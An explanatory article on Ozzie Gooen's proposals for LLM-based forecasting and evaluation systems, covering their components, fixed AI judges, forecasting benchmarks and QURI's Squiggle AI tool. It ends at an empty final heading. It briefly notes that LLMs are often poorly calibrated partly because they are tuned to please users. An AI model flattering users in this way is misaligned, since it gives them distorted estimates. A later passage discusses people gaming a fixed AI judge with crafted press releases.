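# LLM-based epistemic processes: Ozzie Gooen's proposals for AI forecasting and evaluation

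## What an LLM-based epistemic process is

An LLM-based epistemic process, or LEP, is a system in which large language models (LLMs) do most or all of the researching, estimating, forecasting or evaluating. An LLM is an AI system, such as Claude or GPT, that is trained on text and answers written requests. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge. A user might ask an LEP for the probability that a law will pass, an estimate of a project's cost, or an evaluation of an essay's argument.

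The name comes from Ozzie Gooen, a software developer and forecasting researcher. He built Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges of possible values instead of single numbers. In 2019 he started the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that made software for researchers and studied forecasting. In June 2026 he announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI would do no new research and that he was leaving for Google DeepMind.

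On 26 June 2024 Gooen published *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He called it a "rough brainstorm" and said he had published preliminary notes to start a discussion rather than spend months refining them. It consists mostly of numbered claims, some with a line or two of evidence. Its exact wording shouldn't be given too much weight, but it contains the only definitions of the term "LLM-based epistemic process", so it is worth checking where they hold.

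### The definitions and their edges

Gooen defines an epistemic process as "a set of procedures to do analysis work", often on subjects that involve much uncertainty. His examples range from one journalist who does everything alone to a complex but repeatable arrangement of many people and programs. An LLM-based epistemic process (LEP) is any system that "relies on LLMs to carry out most or all of an epistemic ...". Scaffolding is "software used around an LLM system", often to make the system useful for specific tasks. It can be a search tool, a database, or a fixed order of steps that ends with a check for errors.

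He expected most LEPs to produce estimates or forecasts, so describing them requires some forecasting terms. A forecasting question is about something nobody yet knows and includes how people will settle the answer later, as in "Will the new rail line carry passengers by 31 December, according to the operator's website?" Settling the answer is called resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

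A single chatbot answer, such as Claude replying "35%" to a question about the rail line, technically meets the definition of an LEP, though it is a very thin example. The LLM does all the work, and a lone answer is no less a process than a lone journalist, who also counts as one. The answer uses no scaffolding, but Gooen wrote only that an LEP might need a lot of it. Repeating the process is harder, because the vendor may replace the model next week and the user will probably word the request differently. It isn't much of a procedure until somebody fixes the model version, the wording and the settings so that other people can repeat and test it.

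A journalist who gives an LLM a tenth of the work is harder to classify. The "most or all" definition excludes her, but Gooen immediately added that the process "might start at ~10% LLM-labor" and ramp up gradually, which would include her. The two statements don't work together as a definition. Perhaps he meant that an LEP is a kind of project, and that such projects begin at about a tenth. That would fit his comparison to self-driving cars, where light assistance came first and full autonomy remains very difficult. It would also fit his advice to ask what percentage of forecasting or research LLMs do instead of when they will overtake people. But he didn't say how to measure the percentage. If the LLM skims 300 documents in two minutes and the journalist then writes for nine hours, the LLM has done nearly all of the reading but accounts for almost none of the time. A threshold of a tenth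 would also include much ordinary office work, so only "most or all" still distinguishes LEPs from other work.

An automated pipeline is a clear example of an LLM-based epistemic process. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared four months before the post, presented a system that searches for relevant information, generates forecasts and aggregates them. *AI forecasting bots incoming* describes the steps that FiveThirtyNine, a bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, took when asked whether Donald Trump would win the election. The bot summarised key facts from its sources, listed reasons for and against, and weighed each reason by its strength and salience. It combined the reasons, correcting for the bias of news coverage towards the negative and the sensational. Then it checked its tentative probability, adjusted it and returned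 52%.

The border between the LLM and its scaffolding is not fixed either. In Gooen's example, a 2024 LLM asked to make a few changes to a long document would slowly rewrite the whole thing. A programmer could write scaffolding that requests only the changes and applies them with ordinary code, or the LLM's developer could build the same shortcut into the way the model runs. The user gets the same edited document either way. A description of an LEP based on its scaffolding can therefore go out of date even if the LEP still does the same work.

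### Thirteen components

Gooen claimed that LLMs could automate all or almost all parts of a conventional epistemic process, though not necessarily cheaply or well. He divided the process into thirteen components, some of which overlap, and presented the division as one attempt at a simple picture. He also sketched a test for most components, so that researchers could improve one without running the others.

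Three of the components gather information. Data collection fetches the items on a list of wanted data, within a budget. Human elicitation gets information from people. An LEP might design a survey, or email a particular expert and offer a fee. Data prioritisation decides which data is worth fetching, given an unknown quantity that the user cares about. Gooen suggested that if an LLM can forecast quickly and accurately, one can run the forecast with and without a given set of data, measure the gain in accuracy, and train the system to seek out data that produces large gains.

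The reasoning components are more varied. A world model, as Gooen called it, is a store of assumptions about people, organisations and events, held as text, programs or probabilities. It might be ten dense pages on how the next decade will go in one region, and several LEPs could share it. Numeric modelling builds calculations, including Fermi estimates, which break a quantity into parts that are easier to guess. Gooen suggested trying several very different approaches and combining the answers. Squiggle, QURI's programming language for uncertain quantities, falls under this component. Decomposition splits a problem among separate runs of an LLM, for instance by having them debate or by averaging their answers. Forecasting turns the collected material into a prediction. Gooen thought it might need specialised models, because LLMs were often poorly calibrated, partly because they were tuned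 to please their users. Idea generation proposes courses of action, which the forecasting component can then judge.

Two components, question generation and resolution, deal with the questions. Question generation should produce questions that are useful as well as grammatical and clearly answerable. In Gooen's test, a system writes five questions on a topic, a separate system spends a fixed budget on each, and the score depends on how useful the results are to the people who wanted them. Resolution settles the answers by looking up data or by asking a person or an LLM. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting company FutureSearch, have since reported in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that their LLM web-research agents wrote 1,499 varied questions and resolved them several months later. Earlier automatic systems relied on recurring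 data such as weather and share prices.

Of the remaining components, presentation determines which results to show and how. Gooen wanted tests of how often readers misunderstand what they are shown, since many people misread probabilities. Distribution gets the results to the right person at the right time, by email or through another chatbot. Task orchestration triggers all the other components when they are needed, in a way that a person can inspect and debug.

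The table shows how the parts would connect in an invented case, where a charity that runs reading lessons must decide whether to open in 20 more schools. The numbers are also invented, and a real system might well run the steps in a different order or repeat them several times.

| Component | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Task orchestration | The board's request and a budget | Jobs for the other components |
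| Idea generation | The plan for 20 schools | A second option: open in 5 schools first |
| Question generation | Both options | "If we open in 20 schools in September, will reading scores there beat those of comparison schools by July?", and the same for 5 |
| Decomposition | The two questions | Sub-questions: can the charity hire enough tutors, and how do the lessons do with and without them? |
| Data prioritisation | The sub-questions and a list of sources | A ranking, with hiring records at the top |
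| Data collection | The ranking | Hiring records and past test scores |
| Human elicitation | Gaps in the records | Replies from current tutors |
| World model | Records and replies | Stored assumptions about hiring in the city |
| Numeric modelling | The stored assumptions | A formula that joins hiring to test scores |
| Forecasting | The formula and the evidence | 48% for 20 schools, 58% for 5 |
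| Presentation | Both forecasts and the reasons for them | A one-page comparison |
| Distribution | The page | An email to the board before it meets |
| Resolution | July's test scores | A yes or no for the option the board took |

To get the 48%, suppose the chance of hiring enough tutors for 20 schools is 70%, and the chance of beating the comparison schools is 60% with enough tutors and 20% without. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. Five schools need fewer tutors, so if the hiring chance is 95%, the overall chance is 0.58. An error at any earlier step affects the result the board receives. If the charity cares more about attendance than about scores, even careful work in the later components will address the wrong question. The board also can't decide from the two percentages alone, because the riskier option reaches four times as many schools.

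A commenter on the post could imagine LLMs writing plain questions and answering them fairly accurately, but doubted that they could write conditional questions that capture a real choice, put sound probabilities on them, and get the results into a live decision. Gooen answered that conditional questions were a subset of what he called scorable functions. These are forecasts written as functions, so that each one answers many related questions and can be scored on any of them. In the charity's case, the function would take the number of schools as an input and return a probability for 5, for 20 and for anything between. This is a good answer about format, but it helps less with checking, because the board will choose only one number of schools and the forecasts for all the other numbers can't be compared with an outcome.

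### Why it would not look like a prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. In a forecasting tournament, they submit probabilities and compete on accuracy. Gooen noticed that others pictured AI forecasting as software replacing the humans on these platforms. He thought this was a decent first model but a poor guide to where AI forecasting would end up, because the platforms exist to motivate competitive people.

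Gooen argued that once an LLM is trained, it does not need formal resolutions as an incentive, and that in most cases there is little reason to have many AIs compete. An LLM can also make a forecast on request instead of keeping one up to date in case somebody looks at it. Forecasts could therefore be built into software that would never involve human forecasters, such as tools that estimate how long a project will take, insurers' systems for handling odd claims, and programs that pick the best LLM for a job. Provided that the AI itself takes no action in the world, a private forecast also avoids a problem with markets, which is that a busy market on whether a certain person will be assassinated gives somebody a financial motive to carry it out.

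However, resolutions also show how good a forecaster is, and they are still needed for that. A market leaves a public record of prices and outcomes, but a forecast made for one user at one moment may leave no record that anyone checks later. As forecasts become more personal and immediate, less evidence accumulates about their calibration unless someone sets up a separate way to check them. Gooen's proposal to use fixed LEPs as baselines and judges addresses part of this problem.

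Forecasts on demand also take a lot of work if every request starts from nothing. Gooen expected early systems to do only the last step on demand. The LEP would find the most similar stored forecasts, and an LLM would adapt them to the user's question. His rule of thumb was to save every forecast, especially those that took the most work, while watching for breaches of privacy. When a system can predict a run of questions on one topic, it should do the shared research beforehand. For scorable functions, he instead advised starting with a rough version and improving only the regions that users ask about. In the invented case, the estimate of how hard it is to hire tutors would stay in the world model, and a second charity in the same city could use it the next day. His rules of thumb don't cover when a saved forecast expires, so it is unclear whether the charity could still use the estimate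 a year later.

### How far the term spread

The term "LLM-based epistemic process" (LEP) apparently did not spread far. Gooen had named muddled terminology as one way the field might fail, and he soon began using other terms himself. In February 2025 he published *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, about software that can carry out high-level strategic analysis and give insights comparable to those of human intellectuals. It does not use the term "LEP". The two ideas overlap, but a process counts as an LEP if LLMs do the work, however badly, whereas "AI Intellectual" implies a standard of performance. Gooen listed some similar labels from other writers, including "Wise AI Advisors" and "Strategically Superhuman Agents", and hoped for agreement on key terms over the next few years.

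Others drew on the post without adopting its terminology. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) cited it two months after it appeared, in a list of earlier work on AI and forecasting that also included the system of Halawi and colleagues. Finnveden's term, "AI for epistemics", is broader than Gooen's. It covers efforts to make AI better at finding things out and efforts to ensure that people trust its findings neither too little nor too much. The second kind of effort may involve laws and independent evaluators without involving an LEP.

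## Using fixed AI systems as baselines and judges

In his 2024 post, Gooen suggested building a few small LEPs that never change and using them as baselines and judges. They would forecast the same questions as a new system, so that its performance could be compared with theirs. They would also settle questions that have no official answer.

### Portable LEPs

Gooen called such a system a "portable" or "packaged" LEP. It needs only simple web search and some ability to forecast. Researchers could share it, number its versions and run it wherever they liked. He pictured either a web service with several unchanging options that people trust to stay up, or a single Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

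Gooen thought LLM processes would be much easier to study than people. Human forecasters can't forget last year's events in order to be tested on them. Each tournament also has different participants, and their hours of work usually aren't recorded. A stored model stays the same, and when its developer updates it, researchers can study the old and new versions separately. Ten researchers can work on the same model at once, and a single researcher can start 500 runs in parallel. They can change one instruction or piece of data while keeping everything else the same, and they can publish the model's failures without embarrassing anyone.

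Gooen also described LLM processes as "pure", meaning that similar inputs with the same random seed produce the same output. That claim is too strong for most commercial models. Even with the randomness setting at zero, how a server groups requests can change an answer, and QURI's Squiggle AI gives varying outputs. A tester can tolerate some variation if the spread of answers stays the same from month to month, but must run the system many times to measure that spread.

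Building a decent package doesn't have to take long. A commenter on *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, a post about a tournament for bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, noted that the top bot, pgodzinai, had taken 15 to 40 hours to build, and wanted somebody to publish a similar bot as an open standard for other people's experiments. According to Gooen's later post *Opinion Fuzzing* (December 2025), pgodzinai ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six.

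### Scoring against a baseline

Gooen proposed comparing systems by the average difference in their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Outcome | Baseline's forecast | Squared gap | New system's forecast | Squared gap |
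|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | 0.097 | | 0.020 |

The new system beats the baseline by 0.077. Its score of 0.020 is hard to interpret alone, because the questions may have been easy. Suppose it then gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 on three harder questions with the same outcomes, while the baseline gives 0.5 each time. The new system scores 0.16 and the baseline scores 0.25, so the new system wins by 0.09, slightly more than before. A reader who saw only the new system's two scores would conclude that it had got much worse, because the second is eight times as high.

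The subtraction only partly corrects for difficulty. On questions so easy that the baseline scores 0.01, no system can beat it by more than 0.01, and skill can't produce a gain on true coin tosses. If the baseline is unusually weak on one subject, every system compared with it on that subject will look better than it is. Both systems must also forecast at the same time with access to the same data, as Gooen specified, or the later one will win because it has newer news.

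Gooen also had more modest uses in mind, which don't require a very accurate LEP. The prediction site Manifold opened its markets at 50%, and a simple LEP could supply a better starting number. Someone could also run an LEP over public estimates, or over the assumptions in a financial model, and recheck the ones it rates as most surprising.

### Twenty runs as a judge

Prediction platforms struggle with questions such as "Will project X generally be considered a failure in 2026?" because a person must eventually decide the answer, and people's verdicts are hard to predict. Gooen proposed asking instead whether project X will be considered a failure "in an average of 20 runs, by a certain LEP". Forecasters could test the LEP in advance on made-up news from 2026, so its final verdict should surprise few people.

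If 14 of the 20 runs return "failure", the result is 0.70. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between sets of 20 runs, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, so a second set could easily return 0.60 or 0.80. With 2,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.01. But if the model wrongly treats every late project as a failure, all 2,000 runs contain the same mistake, and the average is still wrong despite its small standard error.

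Traders had put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, according to a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The contracts could have followed either official information or the consensus of credible reporting, and those pointed to different winners. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* proposes a remedy much like Gooen's, in which the market's creator fixes the AI judge's exact model version and prompt before trading opens. Somebody would still have to choose between official information and credible reporting when writing the prompt, but traders could read that choice before they put money in.

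Gooen returned to the subject in January 2025 with the post *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions*. He also suggested a way to evaluate strategy advice, where events never settle who was right. A later, more trusted AI would grade today's advice from people and AIs, and forecasters would predict that grade now. Readers could use the forecast immediately, and the eventual grade would give forecasters a reason to be honest.

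An experiment linked to QURI had already tried this with people. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how forecasters predicted what a trusted researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about claims such as "Pre-Industrial Britain had a legal climate more favorable to industrialization than continental Europe". The forecasters didn't know which claims she would examine, so they had reason to take care over all of them. The combined forecast of those recruited from the effective altruism and rationality communities had an average log score of about −0.5, roughly what a person gets for giving 70% to something that turns out true. Online crowdworkers and Van Nostrand's own first guesses both scored about −4, roughly what a person gets for giving 5% to something that turns out true.

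Spending resources on the community forecasters returned about 72% as much per unit as spending them on Van Nostrand directly, though cheap AI forecasters might change that ratio. She judged only eight claims, and she saw an edited version of the forecasters' comments before she ruled, which may have pulled her towards their view. The organisers also admitted that the results are meaningful only to the extent that one trusts her. This problem would be worse with a future AI judge, because nobody can yet inspect it, and a forecaster who expects it to have a silly bias will earn points by predicting that bias.

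### Opinion fuzzing

In *Opinion Fuzzing*, Gooen proposed varying both the model and the prompt, because one model with one prompt may have a bias that repeated runs can't remove. The user puts the same question to several models, in 4 to 20 different wordings, and asks each model to answer as different characters, such as a domain expert or a sceptic. The user then studies the spread of the answers as well as the average, to see, for example, whether one wording raises every estimate or one model becomes pessimistic whenever it plays a policy analyst. In a more ambitious version, an LLM can make 400 queries. It uses about 50 for a broad sample and most of the rest to investigate whatever looked odd. Gooen estimated that 400 short queries would cost between about 11 cents and $3.80, depending on the model.

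Gooen had started a prototype, simpler than the full method. It asked many LLMs whether they agreed that there was at least a 10% chance that the US would not count as a democracy in *The Economist*'s index by 2030, and how confident they were. When he had a coding agent run variations, giving the models an article on the subject changed many of their answers, while adding readers' comments that criticised the article had little effect. The test can't show whether fuzzing makes the answers more accurate, because the index for 2030 doesn't exist yet.

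Gooen conceded that if no model can answer a question correctly, the method may produce a tight cluster of wrong answers. He also wrote that the simulated characters may not resemble real experts, that the method does not specify what background research to do, and that models trained on similar data make similar errors.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared football match forecasts from seven LLMs and found an average correlation of 0.943 between any two models' probabilities. Averaging all seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model's. Some of the agreement may reflect shared knowledge, since the best model's score of 0.497 was about equal to the bookmakers' 0.498. (These scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions, because a match has three possible results.) Whatever the reason for the agreement, the seven models' forecasts are far from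 independent.

### Ageing, leaks and gaming

An LEP can be hard to keep fixed. A copy of pgodzinai would stop working if OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew the model it depends on. Researchers can avoid this by downloading and storing an open-weight model, but the LEP also searches the web, which changes. Unless they also save the pages it uses, a run in 2028 won't repeat the 2026 run.

A fixed model also gets worse at forecasting as its knowledge ages. Gooen's example was GPT-4, which might guess decently at US GDP in 2025 if asked in 2024 and allowed to search. If it were asked in 2030 about 2031, its background knowledge would be years out of date. A new system could therefore beat the baseline by more every year without improving. Gooen thought a simple adjustment might work, perhaps a linear one based on the time since training. It would be safer to run each new baseline alongside the old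 one for a while and measure the gap between them, but this brings back some of the upkeep that a fixed package is meant to avoid.

Testing LLMs on past events is quicker than waiting for future ones, but the models may have read the results in training. Telling them to ignore what they know doesn't work well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites a finding that LLMs fail to "simulate ignorance" of events from before their knowledge cutoff. Gooen acknowledged the problem in 2024 and advised against testing models on events from before their release. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, also uses questions about the future for its main comparisons between bots and people. Relying on future events removes part of the advantage LLMs have over human subjects, because a tester can run a model 500 times in an afternoon but must still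 wait months to learn whether it was right.

Gaming is a more serious problem for judges than for baselines. Honest forecasters can run a fixed judge in advance to predict its verdict, but the head of project X can also test press releases on it until one gets a "success". The democracy prototype suggests that this could work, since one article shifted many models' answers and the criticism underneath it didn't shift them back. The people running the question could hide the prompt or add sources at the last minute, but that would make the verdict harder for forecasters to predict, and predictability was the main reason for having a fixed judge. Few people would bother to cheat when little money or reputation is at stake. For a contract worth millions, a published judge that reads the open web looks like a poor choice, and a person should at least be able to review its verdict.

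### Writing and resolving 1,499 questions

The FutureSearch study is the largest test so far of LLMs as question writers and resolvers. Bosse and colleagues used their system to generate 14,073 candidate questions from 2,500 seeds, then filtered these to 1,793 and finally to 1,499. The researchers estimated that about 96% of the questions were clear and checkable, and that the LLM agents later resolved about 95% correctly.

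An error rate of 5% would mean about 75 wrong answers. Even one can badly hurt a good forecaster's score. A 10% forecast for an event that did not happen gets a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), but 0.81 if the resolver records that the event happened. When two systems forecast the same questions, the resolver's random mistakes affect both scores and largely cancel in the difference between them. But if the resolver shares one forecaster's mistakes, the comparison will favor that forecaster. For example, if the same model forecasts and resolves a question, and misreads the same news story both times, its mistaken forecast will get a good score.

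The mistakes may not be random either. FutureSearch noted that agents find it hard to prove that something did not happen, especially in obscure bureaucratic matters. It also noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, the answer to "will it happen within three months?" is almost always no. A few lines of code that answer "no" to every such question would do well on them, so a good baseline should include that rule to avoid giving new systems credit for it.

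The company used the questions to compare methods. In 10,000 resamplings of the data, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time and GPT-5 came second in 99.1%. Splitting each question into three to five subquestions, forecasting those, and feeding the results into the final forecast improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. A developer couldn't have reliably detected such a small gain with the fifty or so questions of an ordinary tournament. The improvement is good evidence for Gooen's view that researchers can improve an LEP one component at a time.

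Ryan Adler disagrees that LLMs are ready to write forecasting questions. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes disappointing attempts to get leading models to write solid ones. Adler writes questions for a living at Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasting, and acknowledges that AI could make those skills obsolete. FutureSearch has the opposite interest, because it sells AI forecasts. The two may also be judging different things. A question about whether a minor committee will meet by March can be clear but useless, and the 96% doesn't measure usefulness. FutureSearch also discarded nearly nine in ten of its candidate questions, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for questions sees all of them.

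### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

A baseline matters most when it is close to the best available, and AI has reached that point very quickly. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a modest lead for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accuracy. By November 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup.

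ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. According to Epoch AI, it asks only about unknown outcomes, so training data can't leak the answers. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Robert de Neufville explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. A year earlier he had written that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He also works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

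Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts, but the objection is fair. The comparison has to rely on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty, which Gooen wanted a baseline to replace. Software could have answered every new round at little cost, whereas hiring the superforecasters again is expensive.

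Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants can see the market's price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used that price as the baseline. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters didn't beat it either. A high rank on these questions may therefore show mainly that a system has learned not to change an accurate price.

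Metaculus runs live contests in which bots compete against people rather than against frozen human scores. In its spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Forecasters on the site gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). A bot won it, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins.

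The newest team comparison is in Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. Ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They still do better as individuals, and four of the ten beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so averaging does not make up for including weak bots.

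On ordinary questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems and the best people are about level. The questions Gooen cared about most are often of other kinds. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before Alexander's November post, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. People and AI systems also forecast AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance to AI solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which it went on to do.

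Causal questions, such as whether a policy would itself improve the economy, are harder to score because nobody can replay history with a different decision. The Institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Gooen suggested something similar in 2025, listing *Civilization 5* among the ways to check an AI's strategic judgement.

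## Squiggle AI and RoastMyPost: two systems that were built

QURI built and released two LEPs that anyone could try. Squiggle AI, launched in January 2025, turns a written question into a quantitative model. RoastMyPost, launched in December 2025, checks essays for mistakes. QURI published no accuracy scores with either launch, so evidence of how well they work comes mainly from Gooen's own accounts and users' comments.

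### A short model in Squiggle

Squiggle is a programming language in which a variable can hold a range of possible values. It suits estimates that rest mostly on judgement because there is little data to analyse. QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI* gives the example of whether a nonprofit with ten staff should pay for Slack, an office chat service. Squiggle AI assumed that a searchable chat history would save users 1 to 4 hours a month and estimated a return of about ten times the cost. The model below simplifies that reasoning and uses invented figures for the value of an hour ($50) and the monthly price per user ($10).

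```
staff = 10
hoursSaved = 1 to 4
valuePerHour = 50
pricePerUser = 10

benefit = staff * hoursSaved * valuePerHour
cost = staff * pricePerUser
benefit / cost
```

According to Longterm Wiki's *Squiggle*, the expression "1 to 4" creates a lognormal distribution with a 5% chance of a value below 1 and a 5% chance of one above 4. A lognormal distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of high values and nothing below zero. Its median here is 2 hours, and the tail pulls the mean up to about 2.2. Squiggle draws many values from the distribution and runs the rest of the calculation on each one. The average benefit is 10 × 2.2 × $50, or about $1,100 a month, against a cost of $100. The return is about 11 times the cost, with a 90% interval from 5 to 20.

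A reader can learn more from these lines than from the answer "11 times" alone. The number of staff cancels out, so the return would be the same for an office of 200. The subscription pays for itself if each person saves 12 minutes a month. The model also wrongly rules out the possibility that Slack wastes more time than it saves, because a lognormal value can't be negative.

### What a formal model adds

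An LLM can also answer the Slack question directly, without writing code. In QURI's October 2024 essay *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs*, Gooen took such informal answers as the standard to beat. They are quick and often surprisingly good, so a formal model must add enough to justify the extra time and cost.

It lets users change one assumption and keep the rest. Someone who values an hour at $30 can replace the 50 and get a return of about 6.6. A policymaker could enter a private figure for the value of a human life without revealing it to the analyst who wrote the model. People can also reuse parts of one model in others. Gooen gave the example of a function that estimates a flight's carbon dioxide emissions, and he imagined a library of 100 to 1,000 such functions for LLMs to use. He also noted that someone can build several models and show only the one they like, so readers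 need to know how the modelling was done as well as what the final code contains.

A forecaster can also use a formal model to answer many questions at once, which is the idea behind scorable functions. *Scorable Functions*, an earlier QURI post, describes a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance of happening during the year and expects to lower this to 10% by December if it hasn't happened. The forecaster could update the number every week or write a bot to do it. With a scorable function, they submit the formula itself, and the platform can calculate the forecast for any date. Readers can then see the planned forecasts and question them. For example, a straight line from 90% to 10% gives 50% at midyear, but if the event is equally likely to happen on each day that it hasn't yet happened, the midyear forecast should be about 68%.

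A commenter doubted that most forecasters think in functions. Suppose somebody expects life expectancy to follow its recent trend until a cure for cancer in about 2030 adds three years in rich countries and, two years later, a year and a half in poor ones. The commenter thought a sentence described this view better than code would. Gooen replied that nobody could score the sentence, because it doesn't give the uncertainty in the date or in the size of the jumps. He thought a simple linear or exponential model with suitable uncertainty would provide about 90% of the benefit, and that an LLM could translate the forecaster's words into code.

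He later wrote that he had become "much less enamored" of the broad idea. He now expected people to ask LLMs for forecasts as needed, and thought rating the whole LLM would matter more than rating any function it wrote. That seems right for a user with a single question. A function still has the advantage that its assumptions stay fixed while people argue about them, whereas an LLM may make different assumptions each time somebody asks.

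### Does a narrower answer mean a better one?

Gooen's October 2024 essay also describes a way to judge models before anyone knows the truth. Suppose an intuitive guess is a normal distribution centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 30, while a formal model's estimate is centred on 46 with a standard deviation of 15. QURI took the narrower distribution as a sign that the model may be more accurate, if its method of handling uncertainty is calibrated, and suggested using this to filter or combine models.

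The proviso matters because a narrow distribution can score better or worse than a wide one, depending on the true value. If the true value is 46, the narrow distribution gave it about twice the probability density that the wide one did, but if it is 90, only about a fifteenth as much. When both means typically miss by the same amount, the narrow distribution has the better average log score only if that amount is below about 20. An overconfident model can therefore look more precise than a guess but be a worse forecast.

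This can easily happen in the Slack model. Suppose a programmer gives each of the ten staff a separate, independent "1 to 4" instead of using one range for all of them. High and low values now partly cancel, and the 90% interval for the return shrinks from 5–20 to roughly 9–14. A filter that selects for narrow distributions would choose this version, even though the narrower interval comes entirely from assuming that the errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful if the main uncertainty is whether searchable chat helps anybody.

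### How Squiggle AI writes a model

Skilled experts often struggled with the programming that Squiggle required and made errors in their models, so QURI gave the job to an LLM. LLMs didn't know the language well either. Squiggle AI's scaffolding therefore supplies about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of information on Squiggle, along with instructions for avoiding common mistakes. The work then goes through four steps:

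1. **Generate.** The LLM writes a first version of the model from the user's request, including some tests.
2. **Fix bugs.** The system runs the code. If it fails, the LLM tries to repair it, and this repeats until the code runs.
3. **Update estimates.** The LLM looks at the results and changes the model if a test fails or a number looks suspicious. In the Slack model, a return of 1,100 might lead it to find that it had entered the price in the wrong units.
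4. **Document.** The LLM adds explanations and tidies the code. It might note beside "1 to 4" what the hours refer to and why it chose that range.

The user decides how many times to run the last two steps, and can skip them. If either breaks the code, the system returns to fixing bugs. QURI used separate steps because LLMs tended to neglect parts of very long prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the launch version, wrote only about 200 lines at a time. In informal tests, extra rounds of the last two steps improved the results up to a point.

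These steps are much better at finding broken code than false assumptions. Code that runs without errors can still contain a wildly wrong number. The third step may catch an absurd result, but it relies on the same LLM that generated the inputs, and Squiggle AI can't search the web for evidence. If the LLM wrongly estimates that Slack saves everyone three hours a month, it probably won't flag the resulting answer.

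### Early use and later upgrades

At launch, a full run cost $0.10 to $0.35, usually took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, and produced 100 to 200 lines of code. QURI paid unless users supplied their own access to Claude. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside the team had run Squiggle AI 168 times. About 20 people had attended QURI's three workshops, where participants strongly preferred it to writing code by hand. One early user was applying it to research on zakat, the Islamic duty of charity.

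Gooen, the main user, reported that the time he needed to make a model had fallen from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes, at least a fourfold reduction. But he had spent years building such tools and could probably spot a bad assumption faster than most people. A newcomer may get the code just as quickly but need much longer to decide whether to trust it.

Later upgrades mostly improved the coding. On its blog, QURI reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could write significantly longer models, of roughly 200 to 500 lines. It later replaced Sonnet 3.7 with a choice of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and found "meaningful improvements in code generation" in initial tests. Longer models can include more considerations, but they give a person more to check. Gooen had already found it hard to make complex models understandable, particularly to people who hadn't written them.

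### Overconfident inputs and conflicting runs

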